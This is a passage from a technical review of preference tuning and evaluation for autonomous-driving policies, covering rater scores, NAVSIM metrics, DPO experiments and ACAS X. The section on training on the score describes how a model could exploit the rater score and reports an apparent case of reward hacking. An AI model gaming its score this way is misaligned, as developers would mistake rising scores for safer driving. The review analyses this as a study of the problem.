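Published descriptions of the minimum also differ. Xu and colleagues apply it to every final score, while *NTR* (2026), a paper on a driving model, applies it separately at 3 and 5 seconds. Waymo's competition page and *SUV* (2026), another paper that uses the benchmark, apply it only to plans outside the trust regions. Under this last version, a plan that matches a trajectory rated 2 could score 2 rather than 4, which is more informative. But the model could raise that score to 4 by moving away from the rated trajectory in any direction, including a more dangerous one.

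The minimum score also determines how many minor faults count as much as one crash. Suppose one model drives perfectly in 99 out of 100 scenes and drives straight into someone in the other. It averages 9.94. A second model never hits anyone but brakes needlessly in seven scenes, so it averages 9.93 and ranks below the first.

### Training on the score

Tuning on RFS raised the average test score of Poutine, which won the 2025 competition, by 0.08 points. In 300 scenes, 24 fewer cases of needless braking would produce that gain, as would turning about four crashes into perfect drives. The average does not show which kind of improvement took place.

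The gain is also small compared with other differences in Rowe and colleagues' results. Before tuning, the model scored 8.12 on the validation scenes and 7.91 on the test scenes, a larger difference than tuning made. The untuned model came second only to the tuned one, so it would have won the competition too. On the validation scenes, it scored just below the recorded drives' 8.13. That hardly proves that it drives as well as whoever drove the recorded car, because RFS can give the same score to plans that differ greatly in danger.

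Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They trained on 338 of the rated sequences and tested on the other 100, where their model's score rose from 7.696 to 8.211. They chose the version of the model that did best on those 100 sequences, which inflates the result. Four other models they tuned on RFS gained between 0.04 and 0.32.

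Lu and colleagues also identified two ways a model could exploit RFS. The score covers only two moments, so a plan can swerve during the first three seconds without penalty if it is back in place by the third. The score also uses the highest result among the rated trajectories, so a model can learn to match whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest. For training, they therefore scored plans at every second and replaced the maximum with a weighted average. Adding the extra moments alone left the test score almost unchanged (7.965, against 7.990 without them). The official score does not cover those moments, so it would not reflect any improvement there.

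In one variant of Lu and colleagues' method, the score kept rising on the training scenes while it fell on the test scenes. They call this the standard sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. It could also be ordinary overfitting, since there were only 338 training sequences. In either case, a developer without separate test scenes would have mistaken the rising score for better driving.

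### What people notice and rules miss

The case for using human raters is that fixed rules fail in unusual situations. NAVSIM's rule-based score needs the position and future path of every object around the car. Xu and colleagues point out that this is impractical for a flock of birds, which has no clear outline for calculating a time to collision. The rules also penalise leaving the road, even to avoid a crash, and count harsh braking as uncomfortable even in an emergency. A person can see without a formula that swerving onto the verge was the right decision.

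Recorded human driving suggests that an automatic score can penalise good driving. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) applied EPDMS, the extended version of NAVSIM's score, to the trained drivers whose trips make up the benchmark in *DriveCritic*. These drivers averaged 0.90 out of 1 on the test portion. They scored almost perfectly on collisions and driving direction but lost marks for lane keeping and progress. EPDMS gives no marks for lane keeping if a car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. Drivers can easily do that when they pass a stopped van, and it is usually the right choice.

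Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the rules against human judgement on a larger scale in *DriveJudge*. They collected stretches of recorded human driving that the rules scored badly and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. The annotators accepted about 85% of the resulting 33,577 two-second windows. For example, they approved of a driver who crossed a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck, but not of one who crept too close to pedestrians during a right turn.

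On 1,083 test windows, EPDMS had a 58% chance of scoring a randomly chosen reasonable window above an unreasonable one, where guessing would give 50%. Sun and colleagues reached 79% with their own system, in which a vision-language model decides which rules suit the scene and ordinary code then checks them. Because they searched for cases in which the rules gave low marks, these figures don't measure how well the rules work in everyday traffic, but they do show that human judgement adds something in awkward situations.

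According to that system's instructions for the vision-language model, lane-keeping rules can be too strict near roadworks, but the collision rules always matter. This division of labour is sensible because people are good at judging whether an exception is justified, while a program is better at measuring whether two objects will collide.

Simulation also supports Waymo's ratings. In a test reported in the supplement to their paper, Xu and colleagues made a simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it. They scored each drive automatically on collisions, progress, leaving the road and similar measures. The trajectory that RFS ranked highest was also the best by these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for a score based on distance from the recorded path. This is good evidence that raters can pick the best of a few trajectories, but it shows little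 about whether they can tell a bad one from a catastrophic one, because the comparison counts only the top choice.

### One annotator's preferences

DriveCritic also contains human preferences in the form that DPO needs. Song and colleagues paired recorded human drives with alternatives from a fixed trajectory library, choosing cases where the rules were likely to be wrong about the human's driving. The paper's main author, who had more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, labelled all 1,166 test pairs.

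| What the two trajectories traded off | Pairs | Human drive preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the lane or making more progress | 663 | 91.7% |
| Nothing but progress, with the human drive slower | 503 | 60.4% |

EPDMS agreed with the annotator on 41.4% of the pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, though the choice of pairs explains much of that shortfall. A vision-language model trained as a judge agreed on 76.0%. This is slightly below the 78.2% that always choosing the human drive would have matched, based on the figures in the table, although the judge couldn't have used that strategy directly because it had no label showing which trajectory was human. The judge also changed its verdict on about 18% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories.

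No person labelled the 4,564 pairs that trained this judge. Song and colleagues marked the human drive as better in the lane-keeping pairs and used GPT-5 to label the progress pairs. GPT-5 had agreed with the annotator on 82% of the comparable test pairs after receiving instructions based on the annotator's guidelines. The researchers suggest that such a judge could supply preferences for tuning methods like TrajHF. A policy tuned that way would learn one annotator's judgments about progress only indirectly, through GPT-5 and then the judge, and its lane-keeping preferences would rest on the assumption that the recorded drivers were right.

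Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether a second person would agree with the annotator, and Xu and colleagues do not report agreement between Waymo's raters. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether a one-point difference between two trajectories reflects a difference in the driving or the rater's own judgment.

The DriveCritic annotator discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. When Sun and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on DriveCritic, later reused the test set, they removed another 304 of its 1,166 pairs (26%) as ambiguous, which gives an informal idea of how uncertain the labels are.

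The published figures also suggest that, unless some labels changed, the annotator had preferred the human drive in all 304 of the removed pairs. One method that Sun and colleagues tested picks whichever trajectory is closer to the recorded human drive, so it always picks the human drive. It matched 70.53% of the remaining 862 labels, or 608 pairs. That is 304 fewer than the 912 pairs in which the annotator had preferred the human drive before the removal.

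The number of removed pairs, 304, is also exactly the number of progress pairs in the original test set in which the annotator preferred the slower human drive. Sun and colleagues describe a typical removed pair as two safe trajectories with slightly different progress, such as creeping forward and standing still. If these are the same 304 pairs, the cleaned test set has no pair left in which a slower drive is preferred to an otherwise equal faster one. A judge tuned to do well on it would learn that more progress is always better, although the original annotator preferred the slower drive in most progress pairs.

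Removing ambiguous labels is normal practice, and Sun and colleagues reasonably argue that arbitrary choices make a poor test. In driving, however, mild preferences for caution may look arbitrary. Waiting one more second at a junction makes no visible difference in nearly every clip, but it helps in the rare case where something was coming.

### Judging with hindsight

Waymo's raters can move back and forth through each 20-second segment and compare a proposed trajectory with what other road users went on to do. This helps them detect collisions that would be hard to foresee from a single frame, but judging by outcomes can also favour the riskier choice, as in the earlier example of overtaking a cyclist.

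Consider a pedestrian standing at the kerb who steps out with probability $p$. In hindsight, a rater might give braking 10 points if the pedestrian steps out and 9 if not, because the braking turned out to be unnecessary. Driving on would get 10 if the pedestrian stays put and the minimum of 4 if the car hits them. The average scores are then

$$\text{brake: } 10p + 9(1-p) = 9 + p \qquad\qquad \text{drive on: } 4p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 6p$$

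Braking has the higher average score only if $p$ is more than 1 in 7. At a 10% chance of hitting someone, a model trained on these scores would get a higher average by driving on. If there were no minimum and the collision scored 0, the threshold would still be 1 in 11.

A careful rater could avoid this by judging the decision on what the driver could have known. If the rater counts braking for someone at the kerb as necessary whatever happens next, braking always gets 10 and always wins. Waymo's instructions partly encourage this by having labellers find the earliest moment when the hazard is visible in the camera images. But under the criteria, raters must also mark down overreactions to irrelevant road users, and it is much easier to decide who was irrelevant after seeing what they did.

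The selection of scenes probably biases a model in the opposite direction from hindsight. WOD-E2E consists largely of hazards that did develop, so it may contain few pedestrians who stayed on the kerb. A model tuned on such data could overestimate how often hazards develop. Whether the two biases cancel out would depend on the mix of scenes, and a mix that balances them in one city may not do so in another.

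Another difficulty is that labellers pick a frame in which the recorded car has already started to act. The model also receives the car's speed and path over the previous four seconds, and a slight slowing in that record could indicate a hazard. These ratings are therefore better suited to testing how a car responds to a hazard than to testing whether it would have noticed the hazard without that cue.

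### Drivers, passengers and everyone else

Both datasets suggest that people don't simply want a car to copy human drivers. In the DriveCritic pairs where progress was the only difference, the annotator preferred the faster alternative about 40% of the time. On Waymo's scale, the recorded drives averaged 8.13 out of 10, although some of these were by Waymo's own software. A model can therefore learn something from ratings that it would not learn from imitation. But the raters were judging strangers' driving on a screen, so their ratings don't show what they would want from a car they were sitting in, or whether they would accept their own driving style from it.

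Raters watching a screen can't perceive much of what a passenger feels. Song and colleagues left one of the comfort measures out of their analysis because comfort is subjective and hard to judge by eye. Waymo's raters mark down sudden braking, but they have to infer it from a plotted path. A passenger would notice a jolt that a rater might miss, and might be frightened by a close pass that looks acceptable from above.

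People outside the car appear in Waymo's criteria mainly as things to avoid hitting. Raters deduct 2 points for a near miss with a cyclist, but if they decide that a pass was not a near miss, they deduct nothing for frightening the cyclist. They can deduct a point for inefficiency if the car waits behind the cyclist. If a rater gives the pass 10 and the wait 9, a preference pair made from those ratings would train the model to pass, even if the cyclist would have rated the wait higher.

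## Simulator experiments with preference-tuned driving policies

DriveDPO took its preferences from driving rules and recorded human driving, and measured what a DPO stage added to a policy that had already learned from both. Because nobody compared trajectories by eye, the experiment tests the training method without the weaknesses of human judgement, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences would make a car safer.

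### Why late braking is worse than early braking

Imitation learning usually penalises a plan by its distance from the human driver's trajectory, regardless of direction. Suppose a driver stops two metres behind a stationary lorry. A squared-error loss gives the same penalty to a plan that stops three metres earlier, leaving a five-metre gap, and one that would stop three metres later and so hits the lorry. *DriveDPO* describes a similar problem in overtaking, where a small sideways deviation adds little to the loss but can take the car out of its lane or into another vehicle.

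The policy chooses from 8,192 fixed trajectories, which the researchers made by clustering recorded drives. Before any DPO, it learns to favour trajectories that score well on the rules of the NAVSIM benchmark and also lie close to the human's trajectory. The rules have ten times the weight. The DPO stage then builds a preference pair for each scene:

1. Draw 1,024 trajectories from the current policy.
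2. Mark the one with the best combined score for rules and closeness as preferred.
3. Keep only the trajectories with a NAVSIM score below 0.3 out of 1, and mark the one closest to the human's trajectory as rejected.

The rejected trajectory therefore resembles human driving but is unsafe, like the plan that stops three metres late. The researchers also tried rejecting the trajectory with the worst combined score, but thought the resulting pairs were too simple to teach the policy much.

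### What the NAVSIM score counts

In *NAVSIM* (2024), the benchmark's developers roll each four-second plan forward while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for one scene is

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

where NC stands for "no at-fault collisions", DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a minimum time to collision, and C for comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1, and papers report the averages as percentages.

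NC is 0 for a scene if the car is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, but 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a barrier. *MORE* (2026), a paper on a driving model, describes the same softer penalty for static objects. Because of this difference, an average NC can't be converted directly into a collision rate. Over about 12,000 test scenes, an average of 98.5 could mean 180 collisions with road users, 360 with static objects, or some mixture. NC also leaves out collisions that the benchmark doesn't blame on the car, including some in which another vehicle hits the car from behind.

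The recorded human drivers have an NC of 100 because the developers removed every scene in which the recorded drive scored below 0.8 overall. An at-fault collision limits the overall score to 0.5, so no scene in which the human driver caused one could remain. The same filter guarantees the human drivers 100 for staying on the drivable area and for time to collision, since failing the latter limits the overall score to 7/12, or 0.58. The gap between 98.5 and 100 is therefore weak evidence of how a policy compares with human drivers.

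The developers also removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. The remaining scenes are much harder than ordinary traffic. If all driving consisted of such scenes, a policy that collided in 1.5% of them would have a collision about every four and a half minutes.

The score also omits severity. Scraping a parked car, killing a pedestrian and putting a wheel off the drivable area all score 0. Multiplication stops comfort from offsetting a collision within one scene, but averaging across scenes allows it. Failing the comfort check lowers an otherwise perfect scene's score by one sixth of a point, so six such scenes lower the average as much as one fatal collision.

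DriveDPO has the same limits because it uses the NAVSIM score to choose its pairs. A plan that hits a barrier but is otherwise perfect scores 0.5, which is too high to be used as a rejected trajectory. If the plan also fails the time-to-collision check, it scores at most 0.29, which is just low enough.

### What the DPO stage added

The researchers trained several versions of the policy, which makes it possible to separate the DPO stage from the rest.

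| Training | NC | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both, without DPO | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| DPO, worst trajectory rejected | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| DPO, unsafe trajectory nearest the preferred one rejected | 98.1 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
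| DPO, unsafe trajectory nearest the human's rejected | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

DPO raised the collision score (NC) from 97.9 to 98.5, recovering 29% of the points lost to collisions. This is a worthwhile gain, but the number of collisions may not have fallen by 29%, because collisions with static objects still earn half credit. The overall score rose by only 1.2 points, compared with 6.3 from adding rules to imitation.

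The choice of rejected trajectory made little difference to collisions, although the lorry example explains why the researchers designed the pairs as they did. Rejecting the worst trajectory already brought NC to 98.4. Rejecting one that looked human mainly improved progress and kept the car on the drivable area more often.

Some of DriveDPO's gains may be due to chance. When NAVSIM's developers trained another policy, TransFuser, with three different random seeds, its NC ranged from 97.7 to 98.0 and its time-to-collision score from 92.8 to 94.2. DriveDPO's 0.6 gain in NC is larger than the spread between seeds, but its 1.2 gain in time to collision is not. Chance should matter less in DriveDPO's comparison, because the versions with and without DPO share their earlier training. However, the DPO versions also trained for ten extra epochs (passes through the data), and no version was trained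 that much longer on the earlier objective alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

NAVSIM scores also reveal little about the downsides of early braking. DriveDPO shows examples in which the tuned policy slows earlier than before. In the simulation, a following car repeats its recorded movements, so it may run into the back of a car that brakes unexpectedly. The policy would lose points for slow progress, but not for causing a rear-end crash.

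### Closed-loop tests

*S2Planner* (2026) stresses that NAVSIM evaluates only one fixed plan. Bench2Drive instead tests whole drives, on 220 short routes that cover 44 types of situation. A route counts as a success only if the car reaches its destination in time without breaking a traffic rule.

DriveDPO succeeded on 30.62% of the routes, or about 67. TCP, an older policy, succeeded on 30.00%, about one route fewer. The researchers did not report a closed-loop result without the DPO stage, so its contribution to DriveDPO's score is unknown. Running out of time or breaking a rule also counts as failure, so the other 69% of routes were not all crashes. Most of the routes are passable, since PDM-Lite, the rule-based program that reads true positions from the simulator, succeeds on 83.49%.

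TakeAD provides better closed-loop evidence about preference tuning. Liu and colleagues tested training on PDM-Lite's takeovers with imitation alone, preference tuning alone, and both together. For preference tuning, they used SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and so does not penalise drifting from one.

| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
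| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitation only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preference tuning only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Imitation, then preference tuning | 65.85 | 34.88% |

Preference tuning on its own added about 17 successful routes, and imitation on its own added about 10. Preference tuning after imitation added about 11 more than imitation alone. If each route independently had a 30% chance of success, luck would typically shift a single total by about seven routes, so the gain of 11 is encouraging but not conclusive. After four rounds of collecting takeovers and training on them, the policy succeeded on 40.83% of routes. On routes that tested emergency braking, success rose from 36.67% to 56.67%, but this gain includes the effect of imitation.

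The tuned policy drove much better in the simulator. Its average distance from the recorded path grew slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so an open-loop test would have missed the improvement.

Liu and colleagues do not report collisions before and after tuning, and the driving score is a poor substitute because it can rise even when infractions increase. It combines the share of each route completed with an infraction score, which falls when the car breaks rules or hits something. Before preference tuning, the researchers added a rule to get a stuck car moving, which pressed the throttle for a second if the car had stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. This raised the driving score from 56.28 to 61.82, although the infraction score worsened from 0.77 to 0.67. The car was also covering more of each route, which gave it more opportunities to make mistakes.

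Takeovers also came from types of situation where the policy already did badly. Liu and colleagues used different routes for training and testing, so the policy did not simply memorise the routes. The test still consisted largely of hazards the benchmark's designers had anticipated, and PDM-Lite could handle most of them.

### Tuning for style, and tuning with an AI judge

When preferences come from other sources, a policy can become more popular without any evidence that it has become safer. The clearest case is TrajHF, in which Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune a policy on 3,835 driving clips labelled "aggressive". Five professional annotators then compared its plans with those of the untuned policy, and judged that the tuned plan matched the aggressive style at least as well 75% of the time. The figure was 65% for a policy that had only imitated the same clips.

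The comparison isolates the effect of the reinforcement-learning stage, but it measures driving style, and only on 199 clips where the untuned policy had strayed from the wanted style. In one example, the untuned policy stays behind vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians or cyclists, while the tuned policy passes them in the opposite lane. In another, the tuned policy passes a vulnerable road user much faster than the untuned policy did. Li and colleagues present these changes as gains in efficiency but give no collision figures for the tuned policy.

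The reported NAVSIM score of 94.0 and NC of 99.3 appear to come from a model without preference tuning. The aggressive clips come from the carmaker Li Auto's data, and the NAVSIM model was trained separately from that company's ordinary driving data. It also selected its plan from 100 candidates. The scores therefore don't show that a policy can learn aggressive driving and remain equally safe.

VL-DPO uses a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge. Xu and colleagues report a gain of almost 12% in rater score, but this combines the effects of two kinds of training. In their separate tests, the gain from DPO was smaller.

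| Training | Rater score (0–10) | Distance from preferred path |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO with Gemini's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the best-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then DPO with human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then DPO with Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

DPO alone raised the rater score by 2% but moved the plans further from the path that people preferred. When applied after imitation, it added 4%. Training on Gemini's choices led to a higher rater score than training on human preferences, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because Gemini's choices provided 11 pairs per scene and the human ratings only three. The trajectories Gemini chose were also rated only slightly higher than the original model's most likely ones (7.30 against 7.23).

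None of these measures includes collisions. Xu and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a scene in which a jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing. The tuned model makes faster progress than the original, which remains cautious. That may well be the better decision here, but a rater score can't show whether the same tendency would be dangerous if the pedestrian turned back.

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, from later in 2026, returns to rule-based labels. Its planner, EMPlan, learns from single trajectories that the NAVSIM rules mark as desirable or undesirable. To avoid easy examples, the researchers use only the quarter of candidates closest to the human's trajectory. Tuning raised the overall NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6.

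It isn't clear how much of that gain came from the preferences. The tuning stage combined them with direct supervision on a reward calculated from the same rules, and no test used that supervision alone. When the researchers kept the preferences but changed the form of supervision, the score reached only 89.0. EMPlan's final NC was 98.4, but the researchers don't report NC before tuning. EMPlan also hasn't been tested in traffic that reacts to the car it controls.

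### Repairs that break something else

An average score can rise even when a policy starts failing in scenes it used to handle. DriveDPO's gain in NC over 12,000 scenes amounts to 72 fewer collisions with road users. Tuning could have fixed 72 failures and introduced none, or fixed 150 and introduced 78. The difference matters to a developer about to replace the software in a fleet.

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) started with a policy that hit something or left the drivable area in 244 of 1,708 simulated scenarios. They retrained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on scenarios in which it drove unsafely. They also tried their own method, which leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a correction when the car is heading into danger but can still recover.

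| Method | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | – | – | 244 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 111 | 593 | 726 |
| Correction when needed | 117 | 13 | 140 |

Reinforcement learning repaired 45.5% of the original failures, almost as many as the correction, but it tripled the total number of unsafe scenarios. A developer who tested only the original failures would have missed this increase and might have released a far more dangerous policy. The correction also caused new failures, which reduced its improvement from 48% to 43%.

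Guan and Li also criticise DPO because it changes the whole policy and cannot guarantee that safe behaviour will survive, but they didn't test it. They trained their reinforcement-learning baseline only on unsafe scenarios, whereas DriveDPO includes ordinary scenes in its tuning, penalises drift from the reference policy, and keeps a loss from the earlier training. Those precautions should reduce the damage to safe behaviour. Guan and Li's own guarantee depends on knowing exactly which states are recoverable. In practice, neural networks estimate this, which may help explain the 13 new failures.

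### Comparing results across papers

By mid-2026, NAVSIM scores were too close together to separate most methods. Yang and colleagues' survey lists scores on the original benchmark for 21 policies that developers refined after imitation learning, 19 of which scored between 88.7 and 91.7. Three training runs of TransFuser differed by as much as 1.1 points. One policy in the survey, EvaDrive, scored 94.9, just above the recorded human drivers' 94.8. On Bench2Drive, EvaDrive succeeded on 40.45% of routes.

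Only three policies in the survey have both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores. AutoVLA has the lowest NAVSIM score, 89.1, but the highest success rate on Bench2Drive, 57.73%. DriveDPO scored 90.0 on NAVSIM and had the lowest success rate. Three policies are too few to establish a pattern. NAVSIM's developers compared 151 simpler planners and found that the NAVSIM score predicted closed-loop performance better than distance from a recorded path did. But those planners received the true positions of other road users, so the comparison did not include errors in perception. The developers also warn that a good NAVSIM score doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving.

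Policies that score almost the same on the original NAVSIM test can differ widely on the harder "navhard" test. EponaV2 scored 90.4 and SpanVLA 90.3 on the original, but they scored 52.0 and 40.1 on navhard, which uses a different scoring formula and generates new camera views that depend on the car's first actions. Yang and colleagues list no navhard result for DriveDPO, TakeAD or VL-DPO.

On Bench2Drive, the best results in the survey come mainly from reinforcement learning. TakeVLA, the policy Gao and colleagues trained on takeovers by PDM-Lite, has the highest score. MAPLE learns from imagined futures involving several road users, and CRAFT compares each action with nearby alternatives.

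| Policy | Main form of tuning | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TakeVLA | Reinforcement learning after imitation of takeovers | 89.72 | 73.73% |
| MAPLE | Reinforcement learning | 88.30 | 70.50% |
| Drive My Way | Alignment with individual drivers' habits | 82.72 | 71.56% |
| CRAFT | Reinforcement learning | 75.79 | 56.36% |
| CoReVLA | DPO on takeovers by people | 72.18 | 50.00% |
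| TakeAD | Imitation and a DPO variant on takeovers | 71.39 | 40.83% |
| DriveDPO | DPO on rules and human similarity | 62.02 | 30.62% |

The policies in the table use different underlying models, and some may have been far ahead before tuning, so the results don't prove that reinforcement learning is the better method. TakeVLA and TakeAD, for instance, learned from the same rule-based program, but only TakeVLA builds on a language model. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to start from one policy and give each method the same takeovers.

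Tests on real vehicles are rare because few academic groups have the cars, safety drivers and permits. In their survey, Yang and colleagues name HDP, DriveAnchor and RAD-2 as projects with real-vehicle tests, but do not list any of them as examples of preference alignment. The tests used different vehicles, sensors and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare.

### From test scenes to road risk

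DriveDPO and TakeAD give good reason to believe that preference tuning can improve average driving in situations that developers have already identified. The improvement goes beyond imitation and, on NAVSIM, includes a better collision score. These gains are useful to a developer correcting known faults, even if another training method might correct more of them.

Neither experiment can show how often the tuned car would seriously injure someone. NAVSIM's 12,000 test scenes last four seconds each, about 13 hours in total. At 30 miles an hour, a car would cover about 400 miles in that time. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about 0.00008 over that distance. The 400 miles also overstates the amount of separate driving, because the test scenes come from only 136 longer ones, according to the EMPlan paper.

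Simulating more scenes would make the collision score more precise, but it would not give the collision rate on real roads. To estimate that rate, developers would also need to know how often each hazard occurs on real roads, how people react to the car, and which hazards the simulator leaves out. A policy could improve in all 44 of Bench2Drive's situation types and still fail in a situation the benchmark doesn't include.

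The severity of collisions is easier to study. NAVSIM gives some information about errors in selected scenes, but none about what share of those errors would cause serious harm. Its simulator already calculates how the car moves and replays the movements of everyone around it, so researchers could record the speed of every impact, but the published NC score is only 0, 0.5 or 1.

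## Evidence from aircraft and robots

Aviation engineers have used expert preferences to design a system whose failures could kill hundreds of people. Large aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The developers of ACAS X, its intended replacement, asked aviation experts how it should balance collision risk against needless alerts. In robotics, by contrast, researchers use preferences to train the policy itself, as they do in driving.

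### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, and nobody can foresee every encounter. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller. Reversing the advice TCAS gave the first crew would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it.

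Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how ACAS X replaces the rules with a calculation based on a list of penalties and a probabilistic model of where both aircraft may go next. The model allows for pilots who respond late. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision and small for an alert, with an extra penalty for confusing advice, such as telling a pilot to climb and then to descend. Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, counts a near mid-air collision when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other in altitude when they lose horizontal separation.

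The computer works backwards from that moment. One step earlier, it takes each possible piece of advice, averages the penalties for what might follow, adds the penalty for the advice itself and keeps the option with the lowest total. It then repeats this for each earlier step. This takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of the best advice for every situation in the model. The aircraft checks this table once a second.

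Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. If an alert would cut the chance of a near-collision from 3% to 0.5%, it reduces the expected penalty for a near-collision by 0.025, so the system issues it. If it would cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%, the reduction is only 0.004, so the system does not. With a penalty of 0.001 per alert, the system would issue an alert in both cases. The penalties therefore determine how high the risk can get before the system alerts the pilots.

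The developers tested ACAS X on more than 100,000 recorded encounters, on simulated encounters generated from radar data, and on deliberately difficult cases. Compared with TCAS, the 2012 version cut collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40%. But it gave 38% more alerts on approaches to parallel runways. The model used for the calculation did not explicitly include these approaches.

### What the aviation experts compared

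The right costs are hard to choose because their effects are hard to predict. Lepird needed about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes to find out how one set of costs performed. An automatic search for better costs also needs a single score to improve, and the team was measuring twelve aspects of safety and operational suitability. The score was a weighted sum:

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{12} p_i\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ rates a design on metric $i$ relative to a target, and $p_i$ is that metric's weight. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer, 2015) presents a method for inferring such weights from comparisons. Its model of the expert resembles Bradley-Terry, except that only the weights are unknown, not the whole score.

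When outcome rates have been measured, an expert's choice between two designs can show how severe the expert considers each outcome. Suppose design A has 30 near-collisions and 500,000 alerts per million encounters, while design B has 25 and 600,000. An expert who prefers B accepts 100,000 more alerts to avoid five near-collisions. If harms add up, that expert considers one near-collision at least as bad as 20,000 alerts. Skalse and colleagues proved that choices of this kind, between gambles with known odds, can reveal how large the differences in value between outcomes are.

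Lepird first ran the search for several weeks with weights chosen by intuition. The team then showed five of the best designs to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. These groups said which designs they preferred and commented on them. They were pleased with metrics 1 and 2 but wanted improvements in 3, 4 and 12, even if the first two got worse. The algorithm received only the preferences, yet the weights it inferred moved in directions consistent with the comments.

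| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Average result before | Average result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.00002567 | 0.00002566 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.000002227 | 0.000002228 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.232 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

Metrics 3, 4 and 12 improved (lower is better), and metrics 1 and 2 barely changed. Metric 5 rose by 15%, presumably as part of the trade-off. The programme's sponsors were satisfied with the balance of the new designs. However, the second search started where the first had stopped, so some improvement was likely whatever the weights. Lepird acknowledges this and did not have the resources to repeat the full search without the experts' preferences. Lepird also withholds the names of the metrics to protect the sponsors' priorities,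 so outsiders can't tell how many alerts the experts would accept to prevent one collision.

A smaller test does specify its metrics and includes a comparison run. The search for a design began with a weight of 0.99 on near-collisions and 0.01 on alerts. After 50 designs, it was split into two copies. One kept these weights, and the other used weights of 0.51 and 0.49, inferred from an expert's comparisons. The weights apply to performance relative to a target, so the nearly equal values don't mean the expert thought a near-collision was about as bad as an alert. The copy with the original weights focused on safety and gave too little weight to needless alerts, while the other found designs closer to what the expert wanted.

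### Why this is safer than tuning a policy on comparisons

The ACAS X team simulated every new design and could see its collision rate before going further. Without that check, comparisons that halve the weight on collisions would be alarming. The preferences set only twelve weights, and the advice still came from the encounter model and the costs. DPO instead adjusts the whole network, so a comparison about overtaking can also change how the car behaves at a junction.

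The hazards came from radar records, from engineers who designed difficult cases, and from automated searches, so the experts also did not have to think of them. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues) describes a program that searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure. Developers have run billions of simulated flight hours, according to *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, whereas DriveDPO's test scenes amount to about 13 hours of driving.

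Simulation results are only as reliable as the encounter model, as the parallel runways showed. Air taxis had little traffic to record, so *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019) uses expert preferences to build the encounter model itself. This is a riskier use of preferences, because if the experts misjudge which encounters are realistic, the collision rates calculated from the model will be wrong, and later choices between designs will be based on those rates.

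Carmakers could copy the ACAS X procedure by asking road-safety experts to choose between driving policies based on their measured rates of injury, near misses and needless braking. But Lepird describes an encounter with only five variables: the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the current advice and the time left. A busy street would take many more to describe, so believable rates would be much harder to obtain.

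### A robot trained to respect limits

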